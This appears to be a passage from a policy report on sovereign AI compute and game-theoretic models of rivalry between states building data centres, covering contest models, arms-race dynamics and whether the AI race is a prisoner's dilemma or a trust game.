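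The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between the April and August 2026 editions. This could be an early sign of independence, or governments may have become less willing to name their suppliers. CNAS finds it hard to imagine a near-term sovereign compute project outside China that uses no American technology.

The protection a local site gives depends on what the foreign supplier withdraws and who operates the site. If a foreign cloud company stops serving the country, a domestic site with its own operator can take over some of the work. If the United States stops chip exports, the installed chips keep running, but the country cannot replace them or add more. If a developer withdraws its model, as Anthropic did in June 2026, local chips help only if there is another model to run on them. If an American company operates the site, it may have to follow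 US government orders regardless of where the site is.

### Selling sovereignty

The companies that supply sovereign compute also promote demand for it. Yew and colleagues describe how technology firms now sell "sovereign" clouds, language models and "AI factories", Nvidia's term for data centres full of its chips. They reproduce a slide from a 2024 Nvidia investor presentation that maps the company's sovereign AI work around the world and describes nations as "awakening to the imperative" of producing their own AI. They place it beside a 1942 "War Map" in which the oil company Esso presented oil as the key to victory.

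A government might hope that its data centre will be something like a national oil company, a state-owned firm that controls a strategic industry. Yew and colleagues think an earlier stage of the oil industry is a better comparison. Before Middle Eastern governments nationalised their oil, American and British companies held concessions giving them exclusive rights over oil-producing land. The host states were formally sovereign, but the companies had much of the control. A state that buys sovereign AI from a foreign vendor may end up in a similar position.

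The comparison has limits, some of which Yew and colleagues acknowledge. The oil companies came for a resource in a particular place, whereas AI companies are selling one and can sell it anywhere. Nationalising a data centre also gives a government less than nationalising an oil field and keeping the oil, because the chips will be obsolete within years and the government must then buy new ones from the same few sellers.

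The sales pitch for sovereign compute gives some reason for suspicion. Vendors' commercial interest does not make the demand mistaken, and a historical comparison cannot show how many data centres governments would have skipped without the pitch. But according to Yew and colleagues, Nvidia claims that AI factories bring a country economic and geopolitical advantages or prevent it from losing them. The fear of losing an advantage is most persuasive to buyers with rivals, and a vendor can make the same argument to both sides. The US government has joined in through its American AI Exports Program, which offers American technology to countries that want sovereign AI, although many of them want it in order to depend less on the United States.

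### What partial control is worth

Even partial control over compute can be useful. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that many states can control where models run, how public bodies use them and who sees the data, even though very few could train frontier models at the leaders' pace. An export ban stops new shipments of chips but leaves installed ones in place, so a country whose hardware will work for a few more years has time to negotiate or find another supplier.

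Such a country would also need a model that nobody can withdraw, in practice an open one. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes assessed Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. A country that fell back on Kimi K3 would have lost considerable capability, at least for security work, and would have depended partly on China instead of on the United States, but it would have been far better off than with no model at all.

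The risk of a cut-off is mostly an argument for small sites. A government can estimate how much computing its hospitals, tax office and power grid would need to keep running, and the total is unlikely to reach a gigawatt. Negotiated guarantees of access, which Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend, could reduce the need further.

Tanner and colleagues accept many of the aims behind sovereign AI but warn of "duplicative or stranded public investment". Domestic systems may cost more and perform worse than foreign ones, and users would then avoid them, leaving the machines idle. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC all donate to Brookings, which says that donations did not influence the findings. The cloud companies among them could lose business if governments move to their own data centres, though TSMC would make most of the chips either way.

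Whether duplicate reserves are wasteful depends on whether countries lose access to compute one at a time or all at once. Suppose ten countries each keep 100 megawatts in reserve. If emergencies affect one country at a time, the ten could share one 100-megawatt reserve, and the other 900 megawatts would waste about $7.7 billion a year at Epoch AI's rate. If Washington cuts off all ten at once, each will need its own 100 megawatts. The withdrawal of June 2026 affected every country on the same day.

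## How can rivalry push spending above what states would jointly choose?

When a government buys compute for prestige or bargaining power, its spending depends partly on what rivals own. Economists have several ways to calculate the extra spending this causes. The simplest assumes that compute is useful only for beating rivals.

### A contest for a fixed prize

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock published what became the standard model of people who spend money competing for a favour, such as a monopoly. In this model, a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and nobody gets their money back. If state A spends $30 billion and state B spends $10 billion, A has a 75% chance of the prize. Corchón derives the general results in *The theory of contests*.

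Suppose the prize is worth $100 billion to either state. Write x for A's spending and y for B's, in billions. A's expected payoff is then

100 × x/(x + y) − x

An extra dollar raises A's chance of winning by y/(x + y)², so A keeps spending until 100y/(x + y)² falls to 1. B does the same. Because the two states are identical, they spend the same amount, so x = y. The condition then becomes 100/(4x) = 1, and each state spends $25 billion.

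Neither state would stop before spending $25 billion. If both had spent $10 billion, another $1 billion would raise A's chance from 50% to 52.4%, which is worth $2.4 billion. If both had spent $25 billion, another $1 billion would be worth slightly less than it costs.

Each state spends $25 billion for an even chance at $100 billion, so its expected gain is $25 billion. If both had agreed to spend almost nothing, each would have had the same chance and an expected gain of nearly $50 billion. Nearly all of the $50 billion they spent between them is therefore more than they would have jointly chosen to spend.

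If n equal states compete for a prize V and each spends x, each state's rivals spend (n − 1)x and total spending is nx. The same condition then gives x = (n − 1)V/n², so total spending is (n − 1)V/n.

| Number of states | Each spends | Total spending | Each state's expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 billion | $50 billion | $25 billion |
| 4 | $18.75 billion | $75 billion | $6.25 billion |
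| 10 | $9 billion | $90 billion | $1 billion |

As more states join, each spends less, but their combined spending uses up more of the prize's value. States will keep joining as long as they expect to net more from the contest than from their other options. If a state could earn $4 billion elsewhere, five would enter, because each of five contestants can expect to net $4 billion. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) gets a different result for AI companies. Under his main assumptions, extra rivals make each company race harder, partly because each bears a smaller part of a catastrophic risk that all share.

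Spending also depends on how much outspending a rival raises a state's chance of winning. Corchón represents this with an exponent, which equals 1 in the examples above. If the exponent is 0.5, outspending helps less, and the two states spend $12.5 billion each instead of $25 billion.

The assumption that the money spent is lost fits data centres worst. A state that loses the contest still has a building full of chips, which it can use or rent out. Corchón covers a case like this, in which the prize grows with total spending. If every dollar spent adds 50 cents to the prize, each state in effect gets half its money back. Because a dollar of capacity then costs only 50 cents net, both states buy twice as much as they would if the money were lost, $50 billion each. Their expected net gain is still $25 billion each. Total spending doubles to $100 billion, but half of that is recovered, so the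 loss remains $50 billion.

### What would the prize be?

In the model, V is the difference between winning and losing, so fear of losing counts towards it as much as ambition does. If winning would bring a state $60 billion and losing would cost it $40 billion, the state will spend as though it were competing for a $100 billion prize. Two equal states can then each expect to lose $15 billion overall, whereas a truce would have left each $10 billion ahead.

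The formula also shows how large a prize would justify a given level of spending. Two equal rivals each spend a quarter of the prize, so two Gulf neighbours that each built a $38 billion gigawatt site purely to outdo the other would have to value first place at $152 billion more than second. It is hard to believe that being the leading regional computing hub is worth that much. But if customers would cover half the cost, the prize need only be $76 billion, and if they would cover 90%, about $15 billion. Rivalry over a fairly small prize can therefore produce very large projects, provided that customers cover nearly all of the cost.

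For the United States and China, the prize might be military superiority or control of a dominant technology. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that both states have to race because of the supremacy the winner would gain. An article in Lawfare objects that an AI race has no finish line short of conquest, and that the leader's progress often helps others catch up. The size of the prize depends heavily on which view is right. Ignoring interest, a lead worth $20 billion a year is worth $40 billion if it lasts two years and $200 billion if it lasts ten. Two equal rivals would each spend $10 billion to get the two-year lead or $50 billion to get the ten-year one. Because chips age quickly, a state with a short-lived lead would also have to pay again to defend it.

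Most other states are competing for something divisible, such as a share of the cloud computing market. The calculation of how much to spend is the same whether each state receives a share of the prize or a chance at all of it. Dividing the prize makes the race less frightening, because a state that comes second still gets something for its money, but it doesn't reduce what the states spend.

### Unequal rivals

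Unequal rivals usually spend less in total than equal ones. Suppose the prize is worth $150 billion to A and $50 billion to B, keeping the average at $100 billion. Corchón's formulas give spending of $28.1 billion for A and $9.4 billion for B, a total of $37.5 billion, compared with $50 billion for equal rivals. B spends less because the prize is worth less to it, and A then doesn't need to spend as much to stay ahead. Higher costs affect how much a state builds in the same way as a less valuable prize.

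The stronger state, A, may even prefer the contest to a truce. It wins three times in four and can expect to net $84.4 billion, compared with $75 billion from an even split without any spending. Corchón finds that, in general, when two rivals have equal costs, one does better in the contest than under an even split if it values the prize more than about 2.4 times as much as the other does. A would therefore refuse a freeze that split the prize evenly. It should accept one that gave it three-quarters of the prize, worth $112.5 billion to A, and B would also gain, getting $12.5 billion instead of $3.1 billion.

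A head start can reduce spending on both sides. Suppose two states value a $100 billion prize equally, but one has better engineers and would win nine times in ten if both spent the same amount. Each then spends $9 billion, because the leader is fairly safe without spending more and an extra billion would barely improve the laggard's chances. If the laggard improved until it could win three times in ten with equal spending, each would spend $21 billion. The American lead in compute may therefore be holding down spending on both sides, and the contest could become more expensive as China catches up.

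Weak contestants may not compete at all. Against two equal leaders, a third state spends nothing if capacity costs it at least twice what it costs them. Export controls can put a state in that position by forcing it to use worse chips or pay smugglers. Späth's advice that most governments should stay out of the frontier contest makes sense in this model. A government may still have good reasons to buy compute for its hospitals and universities, but a pure contest model leaves them out.

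### When compute is useful in itself

A more realistic model has to include those uses, along with any benefits that cross borders. The following one is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A state with capacity x, whose rival has capacity y, receives

ax − (c/2)x² + s(x − y) + ty

Here a is the value of a unit of compute for the state's own purposes. The cost term rises faster than capacity, because a state uses its cheapest electricity and best sites first. The weight s is how much the state cares about being ahead, and t is how much it gains from each unit its rival builds.

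An extra unit is worth a to the state in direct use and s in relative position, and it costs cx when the state has x units. A state choosing alone builds until cx equals a + s, which gives it (a + s)/c units. It ignores t, the benefit to the other state. If the two states chose together, they would count t but not s, because one state's lead is the other's deficit and the two cancel. Each would then build (a + t)/c units.

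With a = 10, c = 1, s = 4 and t = 1, each state builds 14 units, and the joint optimum is 11. If each state could choose only 11 or 14 units, the payoffs would be as follows, with A's first.

| | B builds 11 | B builds 14 |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds 11** | 60.5, 60.5 | 51.5, 65 |
| **A builds 14** | 65, 51.5 | 56, 56 |

The two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Building 14 units instead of 11 gains a state 4.5 whatever the other does, but if both build 14, each is 4.5 worse off than if both had built 11. The waste is much smaller than in the Tullock contest because 11 of the 14 units are worth having.

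The amount of overbuilding is (s − t)/c, which does not depend on a, the usefulness of compute. The usefulness of compute alone therefore cannot settle whether states are building too much of it. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy and someone who thinks it is worth half as much could agree on exactly how far rivalry pushes states past the joint optimum.

If compute were useful only for getting ahead, a and t would both be zero. Each state would still build 4 units, even though the joint optimum would be zero. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) derives a similar result for financial traders who buy computing power to gain on one another: a planner acting for all of them would cut this spending to zero unless it created new value.

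In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) give states a payoff of the same type, equal to their own AI capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times the rival's. They conclude that rivalry traps states in a prisoner's dilemma. But in their formula, the coefficient doesn't change how much a state values its own capability, so a higher coefficient would not make it build more. It would instead lower the joint optimum, because each state's progress would harm the other more. A wish to be ahead raises spending only if it also makes a state's own capacity more valuable to it, as s does above.

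### The case for building more

In theory, the same formula can imply that states are building too little. If t is larger than s, they would jointly choose to spend more than they do separately.

| Weight on being ahead (s) | Benefit from rival's building (t) | Each state builds | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 14 | 11 |
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 1 | 4 | 11 | 14 |

States that don't care about their relative position build 10 units, one fewer than would be best for them jointly. A little rivalry raises this to 11, so some competition between governments can correct the shortage.

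A state could benefit from a rival's building in several ways. A new data centre may make computing cheaper for customers across the border, or serve as a neighbour's backup in an emergency. If one country trains a model and releases it openly, everyone can use it. An essay in Fortune (2026) argues that global competition in AI is more like a stag hunt than a race, since one country's use of AI does not use it up and cooperation can bring larger benefits. More generally, Corchón argues that a planner would stop many contests that produce nothing, such as a fight for monopoly rights, but might subsidise research contests.

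The joint optimum also rises with the number of states that benefit from each unit. Suppose there are ten states instead of two. Each still puts a weight of 4 on its position relative to the average rival, and gains 1 from every unit that any of the others builds. Each still builds 14 units, but the joint optimum rises to 19 per state, because every unit now helps nine other states. Even fairly strong rivalry would then leave the states building less than they would jointly choose. If customers in countries outside the contest also benefit, the best amount for everyone is higher still.

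The argument for public money depends on who gets the benefits. If they go abroad, a government that builds more by itself makes its own country worse off. In the last row of the table, a state that moved alone from 11 units to 14 would lose 4.5, while its rival would gain 9. The remedy is joint funding, or a promise by each state to build more if the others do. If the benefits stay at home but go to firms other than the builder, the government has a reason to act alone. For example, if private companies capture only 7 of the 10 in value that each unit creates, they will build 7 units when the country would do best with 10. A subsidy could close that gap whatever other states did.

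Neither argument establishes that t is large. It could even be negative, because when chips are scarce, one state's order raises the price for everyone else and may leave its neighbours worse off. Export controls reduce t by keeping the benefits from foreigners. Governments that want compute for a national language model or a health service have little reason to care about their lead, so even a small positive t would mean they build too little for those projects. In the military contest between the United States and China, s is probably much larger than t.

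Sharing could also reduce s. In Gan's model of AI companies, instant publication of every finding removes the contest because nobody can get ahead. He notes that real releases are late and incomplete. Even full and immediate publication could give states only part of this effect. They can share algorithms easily, but a state with more chips keeps that advantage after it publishes everything.

### When each side reacts to the other

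In the models so far, states work out their best choice and stop. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, wanted to describe how rivals respond to each other over time. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reports that Richardson thought of his equations as describing "what people would do if they did not stop to think". If x and y are the two states' levels of arms, they change at the rates

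dx/dt = ky − αx + g
dy/dt = lx − βy + h

The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other. The α and β terms, which Richardson called fatigue, represent the burden of what a state already has. The constants g and h are grievances, which push a state to arm even if its rival has no arms. For compute, g and h could represent any reason to build that is unrelated to the rival.

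A state stops changing its capacity when its equation equals zero. For the first state, this happens at x = (ky + g)/α, which is its reaction function. If α = β = 1, g = h = 5 and k = l = 0.5, with capacity measured in gigawatts, each state wants 5 gigawatts plus half of its rival's capacity. As a rough illustration, if they start at 5 and adjust in turns, they move to 7.5, then 8.75, then about 9.4, and settle at 10, half of which is a response to the rival.

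If k and l are 1.2 instead, the same steps go from 5 to 11, 18.2 and 26.8, and spending keeps growing until the states run out of money, chips or electricity. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* derive the general condition that mutual response settles down if αβ is greater than kl, which roughly means that the two states' reluctance has to outweigh their reactions.

Whether the race settles depends only on the product kl, so a state that responds weakly can stabilise a race with one that responds strongly. If the first state wants two gigawatts for each one its rival has, but the rival wants only a quarter of a gigawatt for each one the first has, kl is 0.5 and the race stops at 30 gigawatts for the first state and 12.5 for the second. Adding a third state can undo this. If three states each want 0.6 gigawatts for every gigawatt a rival has, any two of them alone would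 settle, but all three together would not, because each responds to two rivals and 2 × 0.6 is more than 1. Smith cites a real policy of this form, Britain's rule before the First World War that its fleet should be as large as the next two combined.

Richardson tested the model on the combined military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The yearly increase rose almost linearly with the total, as his equations predict for an unstable race. The fit is close but based on only four data points, and budgets can also grow this way for purely domestic reasons.

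He also thought that observers mistake fear for aggression. If kl is greater than αβ, two states with no grievance can end up racing once they have enough weapons to alarm each other. The same could happen to governments that build compute only because they worry about what the other side's data centres are for.

A state might instead respond to the gap between its rival's level and its own. Richardson's equations then always reach a stable level, and two identical states end up with what they would have built alone, because the gap between them is zero. Richardson considered this version inadequate because arms races do happen. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a qualitative model of AI and national power, also has states invest to close gaps, but adds delays between noticing a gap and filling it. These delays can make a state overshoot if it keeps ordering more capacity because what it has already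 ordered hasn't opened yet.

A compute race may be somewhat more stable than a battleship race. Chips lose value within a few years, so a large stock is expensive to maintain, and the fatigue terms in Richardson's equations should be high. But a stable race can still be expensive. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) finds that a contest between cyber attackers and defenders who invest in AI can reach the same costly steady state from any starting point. Richardson's equations can't be used to judge whether spending is wasteful, because they contain no payoffs and therefore no joint optimum.

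The models also differ on how a state responds when its rival announces a new site. In Richardson's model, it always builds more. In the illustrative model above, it doesn't change its plans, because 14 units is best whatever the rival has. In a Tullock contest over $100 billion, a state's best response rises until its rival spends $25 billion, then falls, reaching zero when the rival spends $100 billion and competing is no longer worthwhile. A very large announcement could therefore deter a rival, which may be one reason states make them.

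### Is acceleration the only equilibrium?

In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) argues that AI development is plausibly a prisoner's dilemma, in which each actor does better by accelerating whatever the others do, but all prefer mutual restraint to mutual acceleration. Computer-checked proofs confirm that universal acceleration is the only equilibrium under these two conditions. Whether AI development meets them remains an open question, and Dasdan says that he argues for them informally and does not establish them in general.

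They do hold in the table above with 11 and 14 units. But the theorem would also cover the opposite problem, in which states build too little. With s = 1 and t = 4, each state does better by building 11 units whatever its rival does, so the only equilibrium is for both to build 11, even though both would prefer that they each built 14. Dasdan requires that one actor's choice harm the others, and this case meets that condition because a state that holds back deprives its rival of a benefit. The values of s and t determine whether states are trapped into building too much or too little.

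The second condition can fail when states are unequal. The state that valued the prize at $150 billion did better in the contest than under an even split, so it would not see racing as bad for both states. Dasdan acknowledges that a likely winner may prefer the race, but replies that nobody knows in advance who will win, that leads may not last, and that an AI catastrophe would hurt the winner too. The first two replies also apply to spending on data centres, though they are weaker where one state has seven times as much compute as the other. Dasdan also concedes that duplicated spending does not by itself show that everyone would prefer to coordinate.

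The theorem covers a single choice between two options. Dasdan proves that if states choose repeatedly, the threat of a return to racing can sustain restraint. With the payoffs in the 11-or-14 table, two states that could see each other's capacity would stay at 11 if they gave next year's results at least half as much weight as this year's.

One conjecture is that competition may push states towards the maximum feasible level of compute if they can choose any amount. That requires each extra unit, up to that level, to be worth more than it costs. A Tullock contest doesn't meet this condition, and two equal states each stop spending at a quarter of the prize's value. The illustrative model also has a stopping point, because costs rise.

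Other models have different equilibria because they give the players different options. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a game between the United States and China whose equilibrium is mutual sabotage, and later adds shared risks that could make cooperation possible. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

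A contest may also have no stable outcome. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) examines two AI developers whose success depends on the difference between their investments. If even a tiny lead is nearly decisive, each developer gains by slightly outspending an equal rival. Once spending is so high that one gives up, the other can cut back, and the first then does better by outspending it again.

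## Is the race a prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust?

Reassurance can be enough to end a race in a trust game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, so the right remedy depends on which game the states are playing.

Researchers have recently built several models to work out which game describes AI. In most of them, states that hurry take more risks with safety, and a disaster would harm the winner as well as the loser. The models concern the speed of AI development, not the number of data centres, so they apply to compute only where extra chips make AI advance faster.

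### How much danger makes restraint possible?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) set out a simple model of the race in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, an American policy research organisation. Two states compete to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each chooses once between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to risk, without seeing the other's choice. The first state to reach AGI receives A, and the other receives B, since it can still adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower state's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the danger of misuse, war or an AI that nobody can control.

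Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3. If both states hold back, each can expect 6, the average of 10 and 2. If only one accelerates, it has a 70% chance of being first and can expect 7.6 − c, while its rival can expect 4.4 − c. If both accelerate, each can expect 6 − c. When c = 1, the payoffs are as follows, with the first state's result listed first.

| c = 1 | Second state holds back | Second state accelerates |
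|---|---|---|
| **First state holds back** | 6, 6 | 3.4, 6.6 |
| **First state accelerates** | 6.6, 3.4 | 5, 5 |

Each side does better by accelerating, whether its rival holds back (6.6 against 6) or accelerates (5 against 3.4). But both are worse off when both accelerate (5) than when both hold back (6), so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. With c = 2, it becomes a problem of trust, in which each side does better by holding back if it expects its rival to do the same.

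| c = 2 | Second state holds back | Second state accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **First state holds back** | 6, 6 | 2.4, 5.6 |
| **First state accelerates** | 5.6, 2.4 | 4, 4 |

Each state now does better by doing what it expects the other to do. Holding back yields 6 against 5.6 for accelerating if it expects restraint, but only 2.4 against 4 if it expects acceleration. Accelerating alone raises a state's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, or 20 percentage points, and being first is worth A − B, or 8, more than being second. Acceleration therefore dominates when c is less than (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 1.6 here. A larger danger makes restraint easier to sustain, because it gives each state a selfish reason not to start.

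In this model, even an enormous danger does not rule out a race. If c were 100, a state whose rival was accelerating would still gain 1.6 by joining in, because both already face the full danger once one of them accelerates. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a different assumption would change the game. For example, if the disaster could happen only when a state that accelerated comes first, holding back would reduce the danger even when the rival races. With the same numbers, the states would then face a prisoner's dilemma if c is below about 2.3 and a trust game if it is between 2.3 and 5.3. Above 5.3, each would do better by holding back whatever the other does.

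Catalini and colleagues expect states to cut safety work to a minimum because defeat by a rival is a more immediate risk than losing control of AI. But their payoff formula leaves out the shared danger, which is equivalent to setting c at zero, so any advantage from being first makes acceleration the dominant strategy. They describe what happens if governments ignore the danger, but don't establish whether governments will ignore it.

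### What changes when states choose repeatedly?

States can revise their plans every year, so Abraham and colleagues also let them choose in rounds. In each round there is some chance that AGI arrives and the game ends. If it doesn't, both states collect interim returns, such as income from the AI they already have.

When c = 1, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if the states choose only once. If they choose repeatedly, they could agree to hold back until one accelerates, after which both will accelerate for good, an arrangement game theorists call a grim trigger. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. A state that cheats gets a one-round head start, worth 1.6 if AGI arrives in that round and nothing otherwise, or 0.16 on average. Cheating also brings on a danger that lowers the state's payoff by 1. If interim returns are the same at either pace, the agreement holds as long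 as AGI has less than a 62.5% chance of arriving in any one round.

Income earned before AGI arrives can undo this. Suppose a state that accelerates earns 0.1 more per round than it would if both states held back, whether or not its rival also accelerates. The states can expect nine rounds before AGI arrives, so the extra income comes to 0.9. Together with the head start, this makes the gain from cheating slightly larger than the loss from the danger, even though both states would still be better off if neither accelerated. A new data centre can earn money from customers long before anyone builds AGI, so a state may keep building for that income even if it fears how the race will end.

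The model assumes that AGI will certainly arrive, that both governments judge the risks and rewards the same way, and that governments set the pace, which the US government mostly does not.

### What if one state is ahead?

Roussel and colleagues model two states competing for superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost all economically relevant work. One state starts with a lead, and each decides whether to race or to pause until development is safe. If a racing state wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the superintelligence. A safe win is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, and every state loses C if control is lost. The model allows C to be greater than 1, so the gap between defeat and disaster can be larger than the gap between victory and defeat.

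Write q for the chance that the rival would win if both states made the same choice. A state whose rival pauses should also pause if C is at least

(W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

It should pause even if its rival races when C is at least

(0.85W/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × q − 1

The term σ represents uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When σ = 0.1 and W = 1, meaning that a defeated state gets nothing, the formulas give these outcomes.

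| Cost of losing control (C) | Equal rivals | Leader would win nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues call the model's four possible worlds preemption (both race), trust (both racing and both pausing are stable), subversion (only the laggard races) and safe harmony (both pause). The effect of a large lead depends on C. At C = 5, it removes the problem of trust, because the leader will pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard knows it. At C = 2, equal rivals could still agree to pause, but a state far behind would use the leader's pause to catch up. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, but we can't infer its chance of reaching superintelligence first from that ratio,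 so it is hard to say which column applies.

The results depend on the 15% figure, which does not come directly from any survey. Roussel and colleagues support it with a survey of over 2,700 researchers, in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and an earlier survey that put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. But median estimates for human extinction are often around 5%. More importantly, these surveys asked about the effects of AI in general, while the figure in the model should be the extra risk from racing instead of pausing, since the model treats a pause as perfectly safe. If that risk is 5%, a mutual pause between equal rivals is stable only when C is above 2.9, compared with 1.6 in the original version.

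Restraint is easier when states have less to gain from winning. If the loser keeps 30% of what a safe win is worth, the threshold for equal rivals falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty about the technology has about the same effect, because a state gains less from racing if it doubts that anyone can build superintelligence. Progress that clarifies how to build it could therefore make restraint harder.

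Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see loss of control as dangerous. They point to the American executive order on AI safety of October 2023, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed the following month, and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. These steps show concern, but they don't show that any government considers the danger worse than losing to a rival. The next American administration revoked the executive order in January 2025.

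### What if rivals can watch each other?

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two AI firms that can change speed at any moment and respond to what they see. A safety threshold, representing the progress of safety research and of institutions, rises at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm goes beyond the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. They can race at full speed or keep to the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

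Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. Whether pacing can last depends on the effective hazard, which is roughly the average yearly risk of disaster in a race that starts at the threshold. The last column uses the invented values α = 20% a year, β = 10% a year and g = 0.5.

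| Effective hazard | Which strategies are equilibria? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 5% a year |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing | 5–10% a year |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Above 10% a year |

In this example, racing moves a firm ahead twice as fast as pacing. If both firms race, their profits grow by 5 percentage points a year more than if both pace. When the risk of disaster is smaller than that, the firms are better off racing together and have nothing to cooperate about, though the public may disagree. A firm whose rival will race regardless gives up 10 percentage points of growth by slowing down, so slowing down alone is worthwhile only at a higher risk. When the risk is between 5% and 10%, each firm does best by matching the other, as in a trust game.

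Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 1% and 2% a year, because a firm that paces itself then gives up little speed.

If the two firms start level at the threshold, they can sustain pacing whenever both prefer it to a race. They are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would see the other speed up and could respond at once. Hidden progress can restore the dilemma. AI firms use new models internally before releasing them, and Fudenberg and Koh account for this by adding a fixed delay before rivals can see a model. A firm that sprints in secret can build a lead and keep it even after its rival finds out and starts racing.

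The longest delay at which pacing can hold depends heavily on the risk. Suppose the firms in the example discount future profits by 30% a year and the risk is constant once a firm passes the threshold. If that risk is 9% a year, pacing can hold with a delay of up to about six years. At 6%, the limit is about ten and a half months.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. But a firm in the model loses only its own profits in a disaster, whereas a government should also count the harm to its citizens, which favours restraint. States may also mind a rival's progress more than firms do. If β were 19% instead of 10%, mutual racing would bring almost no benefit, and the lower cutoff would fall from 5% to 0.5%. The upper cutoff would stay at 10%, so nearly every level of danger below it would produce a trust game.

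The third difference is that governments respond slowly, because they need to pass budgets and persuade companies. This works against restraint, since a rival keeps its head start until the response takes effect, however early the government notices it. But a large data centre is much harder to hide than a new algorithm, so secret sprints should be less of a problem where the race is mainly about compute. Any agreement between states would need to address how well they could check each other's data centres.

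### How a small doubt can start a race

A trust game can go wrong even if neither side wants a lead. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) describes the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could threaten any country with a coast or colonies.

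Jervis cites a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built a line, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built one, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both built, Britain would have "spent a good deal of money and be no better off". The memo recommended building, but Jervis points out that it left out the case where neither country built. A government comparing AI plans could make the same mistake if its officials consider only what happens when the rival builds, and not what the rival would do if they held back.

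The dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack and when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. The second condition is hard to meet with compute, because the same chips can run a hospital's software, find weaknesses in an enemy's networks or train the next frontier model, and outsiders can't tell which by looking at the building. It is unclear whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. If it favours defenders, Jervis's argument suggests that rivals could both feel secure even though their data centres look alike.

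The dilemma is also milder for a state that could survive misjudging its rival. Jervis notes that opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought America's margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead. The United States, with 72% of the world's AI compute, may be in a similar position and could wait to see what China does. But Jervis also warns that a state made safe by its power can exploit others, so the American lead may make waiting feel more dangerous to Beijing.

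Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show how a small doubt can make a race certain. Suppose that falling behind would cost a state $12 billion, and that building alone would gain it $0.5 billion. Only the government itself knows its net cost of building, which its rival believes is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $10 billion. A government with a cost below $0.5 billion will build whatever its rival does. There is only a 5% chance that a given government has a cost this low, and otherwise it would prefer that neither side built.

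But a 5% chance of falling behind is enough to make any government with a cost below about $1.1 billion build. The chance that a government will build therefore rises to 11%, which makes building worthwhile for governments with costs up to $1.7 billion. The chance then rises to 17%, 25%, 34%, 44%, 55%, 69%, 84% and finally 100%. Both governments can work this out in advance, so both build immediately. This is the only equilibrium, even though there is a 90% chance that neither government wanted a race.

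The doubt doesn't always spread. Suppose there is still a 5% chance that a government will build regardless, but nearly all other governments have costs between $5 billion and $10 billion. The 5% risk makes building worthwhile only at costs below $1.1 billion, and almost no other government has a cost that low, so the process can stop there. Let F(c) be the share of governments with costs below c, and d the loss from falling behind. The doubt spreads to everyone if F(c) × d is at least c at every possible cost. Whether it spreads therefore depends more on how many governments are almost willing to build anyway than on how many are aggressive.

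Openness on one side can break the chain. If everyone knew that one state had a cost of $3 billion, that state could hold back, and its rival would too unless the rival was one of the aggressive 5%. A country whose parliament debates and publishes its compute budget may have an advantage here over one that decides in secret.

### Can talk help?

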